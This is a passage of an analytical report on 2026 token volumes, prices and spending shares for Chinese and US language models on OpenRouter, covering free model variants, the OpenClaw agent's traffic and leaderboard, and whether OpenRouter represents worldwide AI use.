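All the Chinese models in the price table use a mixture-of-experts design, so only a few blocks of parameters, called experts, run for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the parameters in use, called active parameters, which are about 5% of the total in GLM-5. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai increased the total from 355 billion in GLM-4.5 to 744 billion in GLM-5, but the active parameters rose only from 32 billion to 40 billion. The host must still keep the whole model in memory, so the saving depends on having enough traffic to keep expensive hardware busy.

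This design lowers costs, but it can't be shown to explain the price gap with Claude, because Anthropic has not disclosed the architecture or size of Opus 4.6, which may use the same design. Active parameters don't determine prices among the Chinese models either. GLM-5 has about four times as many active parameters as MiniMax's M2.1, the predecessor of M2.5, and cost about three times as much as M2.5, which is consistent with a link between the two. But DeepSeek V3.2 has nearly as many active parameters as GLM-5 and was cheaper than both GLM-5 and M2.5.

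Competition between hosts has a smaller effect. A developer that charges too much for an open-weight model will lose customers to other hosts. In February, M2.5 output tokens cost 8% less on OpenRouter than on MiniMax's API. By early April, GLM-5's output price on OpenRouter was 20% below Z.ai's official rate. Even without these discounts, the developers' prices were far below Anthropic's.

Hosts also compete on more than the list price. GLM-5 had five hosts on OpenRouter in December, and the one that processed just over half the tokens listed input at the full $1.00. It served so much of that input from its cache that customers paid $0.287 on average, almost the same as the $0.278 they paid at a host advertising 40% off.

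Z.ai's cloud business had a gross margin of 18.9% in 2025, up from 3.3% in 2024, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under the company's registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, which for a model is mainly computing. Z.ai's revenue therefore covered the cost of running its models by a small margin.

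A thin margin can explain only part of the price gap. To earn a gross margin of 60% on the same costs, Z.ai would have had to charge about twice as much for GLM-5. The model would still have cost well under half as much as Opus 4.6.

MiniMax's gross margin rose from 12.2% to 25.4% in 2025, which the company attributed mainly to more efficient models and systems, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). Sacra puts the margin at 17.9% for the first half of 2026, when the API and other business services brought in 63.4% of revenue. These margins cover the whole company, including its consumer apps, so M2.5 alone could have made a loss.

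Investors paid nearly all the other costs. Z.ai spent RMB 3.18 billion on research and development in 2025, more than ten times its gross profit of RMB 297 million. MiniMax (2026) reported an adjusted net loss of $250.9 million on revenue of $79.0 million. Customers of both companies bought subsidised tokens in the sense that prices did not cover the cost of developing the models. These results don't establish that the state subsidised token prices. Z.ai attributed its better cloud margin to efficiency, scale and higher prices.

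Z.ai's price increases in early 2026 also count against the idea that it was selling cheaply to gain volume. It raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in February and its API prices by 83% in the first quarter. API calls still rose by 400%, according to Mo and Chen of Reuters. Z.ai said demand had exceeded its computing capacity since February.

Z.ai later reported in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* that running its models cost 80% less per token than in January, and that much of the computing ran on Chinese chips. Its GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token, sold for a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

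Some US models also had low prices. By September, when GPT-5.6 Luna topped OpenRouter's weekly list, OpenAI had cut the model's price by 80%, making it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's prices changed much less. In November, its Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20 (Dubach, 2026).

### Which models were free

Four Chinese models were in OpenRouter's top ten in the second half of February, and none was a free variant. The only free variant in the top ten was Trinity Large Preview, a US model. But two of the Chinese models had recently been free to some users, and by late March free variants had become important to the Chinese total.

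| Model | Free offer | Volume while free | Volume afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | Free variant, in January | 416 billion in a week | Under 315 billion in the first week of February |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Test version called Pony Alpha, from 6 February until about 11 February | Over 40 billion on the first day | About 136 billion a day on 15–21 February |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Free on Kilo Code from 12 to 19 February, with a similar offer on Cline | 2.83 trillion on 15–21 February | 2.09 trillion on 18–24 February |
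| Step 3.5 Flash (StepFun) | Free variant, from February to at least late March | 1.53 trillion on 20–26 March | – |
| Qwen3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | Free variant, in early April | 4.6 trillion on 30 March–5 April | At most 3.47 trillion the next week, for all Qwen models |

Free access to M2.5 came from two coding tools, Kilo Code and Cline, not from OpenRouter. If a free request went through OpenRouter and someone other than the user paid for it, it would have counted towards the ordinary M2.5 entry. The end of free access probably explains only part of M2.5's later decline, because use of its Chinese rivals fell at the same time.

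GLM-5's use grew after the free test. In the week of 15–21 February, it averaged more than three times as many tokens a day as Pony Alpha had on its first day, although Z.ai was now charging. The launch under its real name brought publicity that an anonymous test could not, so the growth doesn't show that developers were indifferent to price.

Qwen's fall was the steepest. Codesota counted 9.71 trillion tokens for all Qwen models over the four weeks to mid-April. The two versions of Qwen3.6 Plus processed 6.24 trillion of those in the week of 30 March to 5 April, so all Qwen models together processed at most 3.47 trillion the following week, a drop of at least 44%. Such a sudden fall would fit the end of free access, but the rankings don't show when Alibaba began charging. They also don't show when charging began for MiMo-V2-Flash.

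Free use increased the Chinese lead in spring but did not create it. Chinese models would have led in the week of 30 March to 5 April even without Qwen3.6 Plus. Later free offers had an even larger effect on the platform. Sinolytics attributes a rise of about 150% in weekly volume to free access to Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia is a US company, so free tokens can inflate either country's total.

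### Who received the money

A developer's spending share is its share of the money that customers pay for tokens. It depends on both volume and price:

spending share = token share × (developer's average price / average price of all tokens)

Codesota used this approach for the four weeks to mid-April. It multiplied each developer's tokens from OpenRouter's chart by an average price, based on OpenRouter's price list and the mix of models that popular apps used. Anthropic's average was $7.95 per million tokens, against $0.48 for MiniMax and $0.30 for DeepSeek. This gave Anthropic 46.3% of spending from 12.3% of tokens, and OpenAI 24.2% of spending from 9.8% of tokens.

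By the same estimate, the six Chinese developers with 52% of tokens received only 22% of spending, less than a third of the US developers' share.

The estimate leaves out the 11% of tokens from developers outside the top nine. If those tokens cost the average price, Anthropic's share of spending would be about 41%. The estimate also uses list prices, so it does not account for caching or discounts, and it may assign a price to free tokens, which made up nearly half of Qwen's volume in those weeks.

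Anthropic's average price also looks too high. With the usual mix of input and output, even Opus 4.6 would cost $6.25 per million tokens before caching, and many customers used the cheaper Sonnet models. Older Claude models or very long prompts could have raised the average, but probably not enough to explain the figure.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) is mainly about share prices, but it is a stronger source because it uses anonymised records, licensed from OpenRouter, of what each customer paid. In the week of 13 April, open-weight models accounted for 48.4% of tokens and 15.3% of spending, and closed models accounted for the rest. A token from a closed model therefore cost customers 5.2 times as much on average as one from an open-weight model, a much smaller price gap than between M2.5 and Opus 4.6.

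Borri and colleagues don't publish each developer's share of spending, but they do report the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squared percentage shares. The latest value for spending by developer was 3,436, which means the largest developer received between 34% and 59% of the money.

Codesota's figure for Anthropic falls inside that range but may be too low, because its spending shares for all developers produce an index of only about 2,900. For the index to reach 3,436 with the other developers in the same proportions to one another, Anthropic would have needed about 53% of spending. The index doesn't show which developer is largest, but in Codesota's estimate no other company's share is close to Anthropic's.

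The payment records don't show the exact Chinese share, because some open-weight models come from US or European developers and some Chinese models are closed. Based on both sources, Chinese models probably received between 15% and 22% of spending in April.

Vercel, a US company that runs a competing request-routing service, reported the same pattern among its customers in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Its figures use list prices, and its open-weight category includes only tokens from four Chinese developers that host their own models. The July spending share comes from Plushcap's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, a summary of a later Vercel report.

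| Service and period in 2026 | Group | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Prices used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, four weeks to mid-April | Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% | List | Codesota |
| OpenRouter, four weeks to mid-April | Six Chinese developers | 52% | 22% | List | Codesota |
| OpenRouter, week of 13 April | Open-weight models | 48.4% | 15.3% | Paid | Borri and colleagues |
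| Vercel, June | Anthropic | 32% | 61% | List | Vercel |
| Vercel, June | Open-weight models | 29% | under 4% | List | Vercel |
| Vercel, July | Open-weight models | 36% | 8.6% | List | Plushcap |

None of these figures covers February, but list prices allow a rough comparison for the week of 15–21 February. At the usual mix of input and output, M2.5's 2.83 trillion tokens would have cost about $1.0 million and Opus 4.6's 628 billion about $3.9 million. Caching would have reduced both amounts.

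### More tokens for the same money

Spending is price times volume, so if the price halves and volume doubles, spending stays the same. Suppose a developer moves the job described above from Opus 4.6 to M2.5 and runs it 17 times instead of once. Token volume rises from 10.5 million to 178.5 million, but the bill falls slightly, from $62.50 to $60.35. On OpenRouter's chart, this would look like a large increase in demand for a Chinese model.

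Something similar but much milder happened across Vercel's service in July, when volume grew by 59% and spending by 37%, so the average price per token fell by 13.6%. On OpenRouter, Borri and colleagues found that the price customers paid per token fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026.

OpenRouter's fee is a fixed percentage, so its revenue follows what customers spend. Asplund estimates that revenue per token fell by about 60% after March while volume nearly tripled, which implies that revenue grew by only about a fifth. But Asplund also puts revenue growth at 29% a month for four months, or almost threefold, so these figures can't all describe the same period.

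How strongly developers respond to price is uncertain. In late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues found that even very large price differences did not fully shift demand. They concluded that closed models kept the most valuable work while cheap open-weight models took on volume from customers who cared more about cost. Tunguz (2025) drew the same conclusion from their data in *The Bifurcation in the AI Market*.

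A study of OpenRouter's public data by Demirer and colleagues found that a 1% price cut raised an open-weight model's volume by slightly more than 1%. When Borri and colleagues later used detailed records to compare hosts of the same model on the same day, the effect became too small to distinguish from zero. Their result covers only the choice of host, so it doesn't show how many developers would leave Claude for a model at a twentieth of the price.

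Customers can also add cheap tokens without cutting their existing spending. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Total spending rose 43% that month. In June, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% to 61%, but total spending grew 27%, so customers spent about 19% more on Claude than in May.

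## AI agents and the OpenClaw leaderboard of March 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, used about 13% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week when Chinese models first overtook US ones, and about 24% by the third week of March. The "OpenClaw leaderboard" that Chinese models swept that month very probably ranked models by the number of tokens they processed for OpenClaw's users, which is a measure of use rather than quality.

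### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent asks a model what to do, carries out the action, such as opening a file or running a command, and adds the result to a history of its work. A model normally keeps no memory between requests, so the agent has to send this growing history each time.

Take a task of 50 steps. The first prompt has 10,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and the model writes 500 tokens each time. The task uses:

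- 50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,950,000 prompt tokens
- 50 × 500 = 25,000 completion tokens

That makes about 2.98 million tokens. A single exchange with the same first prompt uses 10,500, so the agent uses about 283 times as many. With 100 steps instead of 50, the total would be 10.95 million, nearly four times as many, because the repeated history grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

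The last prompt in the 50-step task is only 108,000 tokens long, so more than 96% of the prompt tokens across the task are text that the agent had already sent. Many agents shorten their history to limit this repetition. If this agent kept each prompt to 50,000 tokens or fewer, the task would still use 2.1 million tokens.

Token use varies widely across real tasks. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* says an agent uses five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat conversation. It also gives hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens for an agent's task and thousands for a chat, which usually implies a larger multiple. MiniMax's average of 3.52 million tokens per bug fix is close to the 50-step example.

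Caching lowers the price of repeated text but does not reduce the token count. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* gives the example of a request with 10,339 prompt tokens, 10,318 of them from the cache, and 60 completion tokens, for a total of 10,399. OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* also lists cached tokens as part of the prompt count. OpenRouter adds prompt and completion tokens for its rankings and mentions no deduction for caching, so cached input almost certainly counts in full. The example request would therefore add 10,399 tokens to the model's total in the rankings, although the model read only 21 new tokens and wrote 60.

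### The growth of agents before February

Programming rose from roughly 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% in late November, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average completion nearly tripled. Programming caused most of the growth in prompt length. Coding requests often exceeded 20,000 prompt tokens, while prompts for other purposes stayed short.

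The programming shares are estimates. OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who had agreed to share data, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Its labels were consistent only from May 2025, so the 11% figure for the start of 2025 is less reliable than the later one.

Programming is also an imperfect measure of agent use, because a person can paste code into a chat. Aubakirova and colleagues found two other signs of the shift. A growing share of tokens came from requests in which the model called a tool, such as a web search. The share of tokens from models trained to reason before answering also rose, from almost zero in early 2025 to more than half.

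By February, agents were producing more than half of OpenRouter's output tokens, according to Gülen's article for Dataconomy. Later figures suggest a smaller share. In August, PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reported that agents used close to five times as many tokens as human users, and about fourteen times as many as they had in February. OpenRouter was then processing around 70 trillion tokens a week, so agents would have used about 4 trillion a week in February, or roughly a third of February's total. The two sources probably define agents differently.

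The growth of AI agents increased token usage for whichever models their users chose, but did not by itself favour Chinese models. For most of 2025, Anthropic received more than 60% of the money spent on programming through OpenRouter, and requests that gave models tools to use went mainly to models such as Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash. In early 2026, many users of agents chose Chinese models.

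### What OpenClaw is and how it spread

OpenClaw is free software created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. It can manage files, browse the web and run commands. It can work around the clock, so it may keep using tokens while its owner sleeps.

The project's first code dates from 25 November 2025. Steinberger later named the program Clawdbot, after Anthropic's Claude. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic complained about the trademark, and OpenClaw three days later. On 14 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after OpenClaw. By 15 February the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub (Willison, 2026).

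The program was especially popular in China, where people called running it "raising a lobster". Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) describes shops in some cities running out of Mac minis, the small Apple computers that many people ran it on. According to a CNBC report republished in Torre News' *Lobster buffet* (2026), use in China had passed use in the United States by mid-March. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese technology companies responded with their own products, and that Tencent was working on an agent for its WeChat app. Much of the Chinese use probably never reached OpenRouter, since people in China could buy tokens directly from Chinese developers.

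OpenClaw has no model of its own. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the user chooses a primary model and can list fallbacks, which the program tries in order if the primary fails. The user can also switch models during a conversation by using a short command.

### OpenClaw's share of the traffic

a16z's *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm, reported in February that OpenClaw had risen to about 13% of all OpenRouter tokens within two weeks, mostly through open-weight models. A post by GPTProto Official gives weekly values from the firm's chart: about 6.7% in the week of 2 February and 13% in the week of 9 February. The post also puts OpenClaw's volume in the second week at about 180 billion tokens, which must be wrong. At 13% of the platform's total, it would have been nearly 1.6 trillion.

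A 23 March copy of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* lists OpenClaw at 4.97 trillion tokens for the week, up 71%. The table compares these figures with the platform totals, in trillions of tokens, and ≈ marks estimates.

| Period in 2026 | OpenClaw | Whole platform | OpenClaw's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 February | ≈0.6 | ≈8.9 | ≈6.7% |
| 9–15 February | ≈1.6 | ≈12.1 | 13% |
| 9–15 March | ≈2.9 | 16.9 | 17% |
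| 16–22 March | 4.97 | 20.4 | 24% |
| One day in mid-September | 0.184 | ≈18 | 1% |

The 23 March copy also lists OpenClaw among the most popular apps, with 13.7 trillion tokens, probably for the previous 30 days. Subtracting the last two weeks' tokens leaves 5.8 trillion for the other 16 days, or about 2.5 trillion a week, which is consistent with a steady rise from mid-February.

Between the weeks of 9–15 March and 16–22 March, OpenClaw's volume grew by about 2.1 trillion tokens, nearly 60% of OpenRouter's total growth of 3.5 trillion. OpenRouter's volume grew again the following week, to 22.7 trillion tokens, and Li named OpenClaw as the driver in *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*.

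No earlier application on OpenRouter was as large as OpenClaw. At about the start of January, the largest on OpenRouter's list was Janitor AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. It had 50.2 billion tokens, apparently for one day, or 19% of the total for the top twenty applications. On the list from 23 March, OpenClaw had 671 billion tokens for one day, or 59% of the top twenty's total. Kilo Code was second with 176 billion, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was third with 65.6 billion. These lists cover only public applications that agree to tracking, so they may leave out other large users.

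OpenClaw's importance had declined by mid-September, when it ranked eighth on OpenRouter's list with 184 billion tokens in a day. Hermes Agent, another open-source agent, ranked first with 1.61 trillion.

### Which leaderboard Chinese models swept

City News Service's *Shanghai AI Models Surge in Global Popularity* (13 March 2026) claimed that Chinese models held the top three places on the OpenClaw leaderboard: StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, in that order. OpenClaw is an agent that people use, but the article called it an "open-source testing ground", which would mean that the leaderboard ranks models by quality. The article gave no scores, token counts or dates for the ranking.

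The leaderboard's description fits OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*, which ranks twenty models by the tokens they processed for OpenClaw through OpenRouter over the previous thirty days. OpenRouter states that the rankings "reflect adoption, not model quality or benchmark performance". If the March list also used a thirty-day period, it covered roughly mid-February to mid-March.

The order of the models makes it unlikely that the leaderboard measured how often they completed OpenClaw tasks. Step 3.5 Flash had lower published scores than Kimi K2.5 and M2.5 in both bug fixing and web research, and a test of task completion would probably have put at least one Claude or GPT model in the top three. City News Service also mentioned the leaderboard directly after OpenRouter's weekly token totals, so it probably took both from OpenRouter's website.

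Step 3.5 Flash's first place is easier to explain if the leaderboard ranked models by use, because the model was free on OpenRouter. M2.5 was still the most used model across the whole platform at the time, so OpenClaw's users evidently made different choices from OpenRouter's other customers.

A later version of the ranking, on OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page in early December, includes token counts. A StepFun model, Step 5 Preview, was again first, with 3.03 trillion tokens for the month. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was second with 1.54 trillion, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash was third with 1.41 trillion. Eight of the ten most used models were Chinese, and together they processed about 77% of OpenClaw's 10.5 trillion tokens.

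### Why OpenClaw's users chose Chinese models

Default settings are a poor explanation for the use of Chinese models in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's documentation, in a version probably written after March, advises users to use the strongest recent model as their primary one and keep cheaper models as fallbacks for less important work. Its sample configuration uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the setup program helps users connect to OpenAI and Anthropic. Users who followed the documentation would have ended up with a US model.

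However, OpenClaw has a command that searches OpenRouter for free models, tests them and can make the best candidate the primary model. It ranks them first by image support, then by speed in using tools, the length of text they can accept and the number of parameters. In early 2026, this could have sent users to the Chinese model Step 3.5 Flash, but also to the free variant of Trinity Large Preview, a US model.

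Tutorials may have influenced users' choice of model as much as the software did. An OpenClaw guide from Datawhale, a Chinese learning community, lists the free variant of Step 3.5 Flash first among its example model names, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. A beginner who copied the first example would have used a Chinese model for free. But the guide, like OpenClaw's documentation, recommends the most capable model available as the primary one.

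Free access can explain Step 3.5 Flash's position, but Kimi K2.5 and M2.5 were paid entries on OpenRouter, and low cost is the better explanation for theirs. At February list prices and without caching, the 50-step task would cost $0.91 on M2.5 and $15.38 on Opus 4.6. The owner of an agent that runs all day would notice that difference, though someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day might not.

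Yuan Guoxing, a technology blogger quoted by Global Voices, estimated that an OpenClaw user spends 30 to 80 yuan (roughly $4 to $11) a month on tokens from cheap Chinese models, and that this was barely enough to keep the agent running. The same budget would not cover one 50-step task on Opus 4.6 without caching, but it would cover one to four if nearly all the repeated text were cached.

### Could a few applications have produced the February lead?

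OpenClaw's volume in the week of 9–15 February, about 1.57 trillion tokens, was larger than the Chinese lead of 1.18 trillion. But removing OpenClaw's tokens would have lowered both national totals, because some of its users chose US models. Removing them reverses the lead only if

c − u > L / V

where c and u are the shares of OpenClaw's tokens that went to the named Chinese and US models, L is the Chinese lead and V is OpenClaw's volume. For that week, the gap between the two shares had to exceed 75 percentage points. If 80% of OpenClaw's tokens went to the named Chinese models, for example, less than 5% could have gone to the named US ones.

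The table applies this to the weeks when Chinese models led, with volumes in trillions of tokens. It assumes that OpenClaw still had 13% of the platform's tokens on 16–22 February and uses the estimate of 2.5 trillion for 2–8 March.

| Week in 2026 | Chinese lead | OpenClaw's volume | Gap needed to reverse the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | 1.18 | ≈1.57 | 75 points |
| 16–22 February | 2.46 | ≈1.81 | Impossible |
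| 2–8 March | 0.56 | ≈2.5 | 22 points |
| 9–15 March | 1.40 | ≈2.9 | 48 points |
| 16–22 March | 3.82 | 4.97 | 77 points |

a16z said that most of OpenClaw's tokens in February went through open-weight models, but its mix of models that month is otherwise unknown. In December, Chinese models led US models by about 72 points among OpenClaw's ten most used models. If the lead was that large in February, Chinese models would have been barely ahead on 9–15 February without OpenClaw. The February lead was probably smaller, since some open-weight models were American and some Chinese tokens went to models outside the top nine.

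OpenClaw's volume rose that week by at most about 1 trillion tokens from the week before, while the Chinese total rose by 1.85 trillion. Even if every additional OpenClaw token went to a named Chinese model, the Chinese total without those tokens would have been about 3.1 trillion, still slightly above the US total of 2.94 trillion. OpenClaw made the first overtaking larger but probably did not cause it alone.

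OpenClaw and Kilo Code together could have reversed the lead more easily. Kilo Code's volume on OpenRouter rose from about 0.3 trillion tokens a week in January to 1.2 trillion by March. If its mid-February volume was between those figures, the two applications accounted for 16% to 23% of the platform's tokens, and the gap needed to reverse the lead falls to between 43 and 62 points. A gap of that size is plausible for the week in which Kilo Code began offering M2.5 free, provided that the free requests went through OpenRouter.

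Chinese models' lead in the week of 2–8 March depended much more on OpenClaw. A gap of 22 points was enough to reverse it, and the three models OpenClaw's users chose most around then were all Chinese. Without OpenClaw, US models would probably have stayed ahead that week.

OpenClaw's users each chose their own model, whereas a company that runs its own service can move all its users to another model in an afternoon. But the users' choices were not fully independent, because many of them read the same tutorials and saw the same free offers. A change in one popular free offer could therefore shift a large part of OpenClaw's volume and change the national totals.

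By the end of the year, the Chinese lead no longer depended on OpenClaw. OpenClaw used 10.5 trillion tokens in a month, less than a tenth of the Chinese lead of 110 trillion in the week of 30 November to 6 December.

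## Whether OpenRouter traffic represents AI use worldwide

OpenRouter handled about 1% of the world's AI tokens in early 2026, and its customers are not typical AI users, so its rankings can't show which country's models are used most worldwide. They do show that developers' choices changed, including at US companies, which by July were sending most of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models.

News reports often presented OpenRouter traffic as worldwide AI use. AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide called OpenRouter's 20.4 trillion tokens for 16–22 March "global AI model token consumption", and GMT8 Press described the platform's 27 trillion tokens two weeks later in much the same way. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* presented the highest weekly share in the 2025 study of OpenRouter's traffic as a share of global use. The International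 Energy Agency was more careful and titled its chart *AI use on OpenRouter* (2026).

OpenRouter's figures can represent worldwide AI use only if the platform is large enough to matter, its customers choose models much as other people do, and the use it misses is not skewed towards either country's models.

### OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens

Few companies publish token counts, and those that do count different things. Google said in October 2025 that its products processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, a total that includes AI features in products such as Search. It later said that customers were sending its models more than 10 billion tokens a minute through its API. Microsoft reported more than 500 trillion tokens in the year to June 2025 for Foundry, its service for building AI applications. The figure Aubakirova and colleagues give for OpenAI covers its API but not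 ChatGPT. China's National Data Administration put the country's use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026.

The table converts these figures to daily averages.

| Service or country | Period | Trillions of tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 9–15 February 2026 | ≈1.7 |
| OpenRouter | 16–22 March 2026 | 2.9 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Year to June 2025 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 8.6 |
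| Google's API, direct customers | Last quarter of 2025 | 14.4 |
| Google, all products | October 2025 | 42 |
| China, all services | March 2026 | 140 |

At the official rate, China would have processed the "global" 20.4 trillion tokens in about three and a half hours.

OpenRouter must have carried less than 1.5% of the world's tokens in March 2026. Its volume that month was 1.5% of the combined figures for China, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which add up to about 192 trillion tokens a day. That total leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Meta and many others, and the US figures in it were already at least five months old. Only the lower end of the common estimate of 1–2% is plausible for March, because a 2% share would require a world total of 146 trillion tokens a day, barely more than China's alone. In the week of 9–15 February, the share was probably below 1%.

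These calculations rely heavily on the Chinese figure, which may be based on a different method of counting tokens from OpenRouter's. OpenRouter's March volume was at most about 6% of the world total excluding China.

OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens has probably risen since March. OpenRouter processed 235 trillion tokens in the week of 30 November to 6 December, or 33.6 trillion a day, nearly twelve times its March rate. Its share would not have risen if the world's total had grown as fast.

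OpenRouter's traffic is not a random sample of AI use, because its customers choose to use the service. If it were random, its small share would not matter, since pollsters measure the opinions of whole countries by surveying far less than 1% of the population. Fortune (2026) compared OpenRouter to a Nielsen rating, the standard measure of US television audiences. But Nielsen recruits households to match the population, and OpenRouter's data cover only the customers who sign up.

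The Chinese share of the world's tokens can be written as

w = s × p + (1 − s) × r

where s is OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens, p is the Chinese share on OpenRouter and r is the Chinese share everywhere else. If s is 1.5%, doubling the Chinese share on OpenRouter from 30% to 60% raises the world figure by less than half a percentage point. Almost everything depends on r, which OpenRouter doesn't measure.

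### Where the customers are

Aubakirova and colleagues divided OpenRouter's tokens by country, using each account's billing location. Some news reports wrongly presented these token shares as shares of users. One customer running an agent all day can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking short questions.

| Billing country | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| United States | 47.17% |
| Singapore | 9.21% |
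| Germany | 7.51% |
| China | 6.01% |
| South Korea | 2.88% |
| Netherlands | 2.65% |
| United Kingdom | 2.52% |
| Canada | 1.90% |
| Japan | 1.77% |
| India | 1.62% |
| All others | 16.76% |

A billing address can differ from the place where people work because, as Aubakirova and colleagues note, some customers pay through third parties and a large company may bill several regions through one account. Singapore has about six million people, so much of its 9.21% probably came from companies operating elsewhere, some of them perhaps Chinese. Even if all of Singapore's share came from Chinese customers, China's share would have been only about 15%.

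The language of the prompts also suggests a modest Chinese presence. Simplified Chinese made up 4.95% of tokens and English 82.87%. This is weak evidence, because a Chinese programmer's prompts may consist mostly of code and English instructions.

North America accounts for 47.22% of tokens in the study's regional list, but the United States and Canada together account for 49.07% in its country list. The two lists may cover different periods. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison between the United States and China.

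This split allows a rough test of whether customers in China produced the February lead. The Chinese models in National Business Daily's count had about 34% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 9–15 February. If the 2025 split still held, customers in China and Singapore could have supplied at most 15 percentage points of that, so most of the Chinese models' volume would have come from other countries. But the Chinese lead that week was only about 10 points, so these customers could have produced that lead if they used Chinese models almost exclusively.

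Asia's share of spending on OpenRouter grew from about 13% to 31% during the study period, so customers there may have had a larger effect on its traffic by February.

OpenRouter's customers are even less typical of the world's AI users. Customers in China accounted for about 6% of OpenRouter's tokens, but the country's official token total is more than twice the combined figures for Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

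### What the customers do

OpenRouter mainly serves developers, and programming made up more than half of its tokens by late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay, in which people write stories or chat with fictional characters, used nearly as many tokens as programming over the period they studied. More than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens often came from roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, while programming and technology made up more than 80% of Anthropic's.

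Few companies or members of the public use AI in these proportions. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the dominance of English partly to the "developer-centric skew" of OpenRouter's customers, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the platform as representative.

The way customers pay probably matters most for the comparison between countries. On OpenRouter, developers see the prices of competing models side by side and pay for every token, whereas most people use chatbots for free or through a subscription. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) reported that Chinese models cost one-sixth to one-fourth as much as their US rivals. They concluded that price explained little of the public's adoption of models, because free versions hide the difference. OpenRouter's customers see the full difference, so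 they should favour Chinese models more than the market as a whole does.

### The Chinese share among US companies

OpenRouter's data on US companies avoids part of this problem by leaving out customers in China. The table shows the share of these companies' OpenRouter volume that went to Chinese models. The January figure comes from Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, which reported that the share had tripled since mid-January.

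| Period | Chinese share of US companies' tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | Quartz |
| Twelve months before 8 February 2026 | 11% on average | Quartz |
| Mid-January 2026 | ≈19% | Wallstreetcn |
| Each week from 8 February to about early July | Over 30%, with a peak of 46% | Quartz |
| First week of July | 63% | Wallstreetcn |
| Mid-July | ≈58% | Wallstreetcn |

The rise began well before February. If the average was 11% over twelve months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025, it must have been roughly 16% from July 2025 to early February. The releases around Lunar New Year then roughly doubled it.

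The July figures are less consistent. Quartz, citing CNBC, gave a peak of 46% in early July, so a figure of 63% for the first week of that month implies a sudden jump or a different method. Wallstreetcn also calls 58% a record while reporting 63% for one week, so the 58% may be an average over several weeks. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg for a figure of roughly 60%, so Chinese models almost certainly had a majority by then.

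US companies using OpenRouter sent more tokens to US models than to Chinese ones until March, although Chinese models had first led the newspaper's count in February. Either OpenRouter's other customers produced the February lead, or the count of nine models exaggerated it.

By mid-July, Chinese models accounted for about 58% of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter. Their share of all tokens on the platform was similar, at least 57% in the week of 20–26 July. Customers in China therefore could not explain the Chinese lead at that point.

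However, these percentages cover only US companies that use OpenRouter, and few do. According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), 6.1% of the payments company Ramp's business customers that paid for AI in July were paying for model-serving platforms, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms give access to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. OpenRouter is one of several such platforms, so the 58% figure covers at most 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers.

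### What OpenRouter misses

Some of the use that OpenRouter misses favours US models and some favours Chinese ones.

| Use outside OpenRouter | Models it undercounts more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| API customers who buy directly from a US developer or through a cloud provider | US | OpenAI's API alone was several times OpenRouter's size |
| Chatbots and apps outside China | US | US services received most website visits |
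| Apps and APIs inside China | Chinese | Customers mostly use domestic services |
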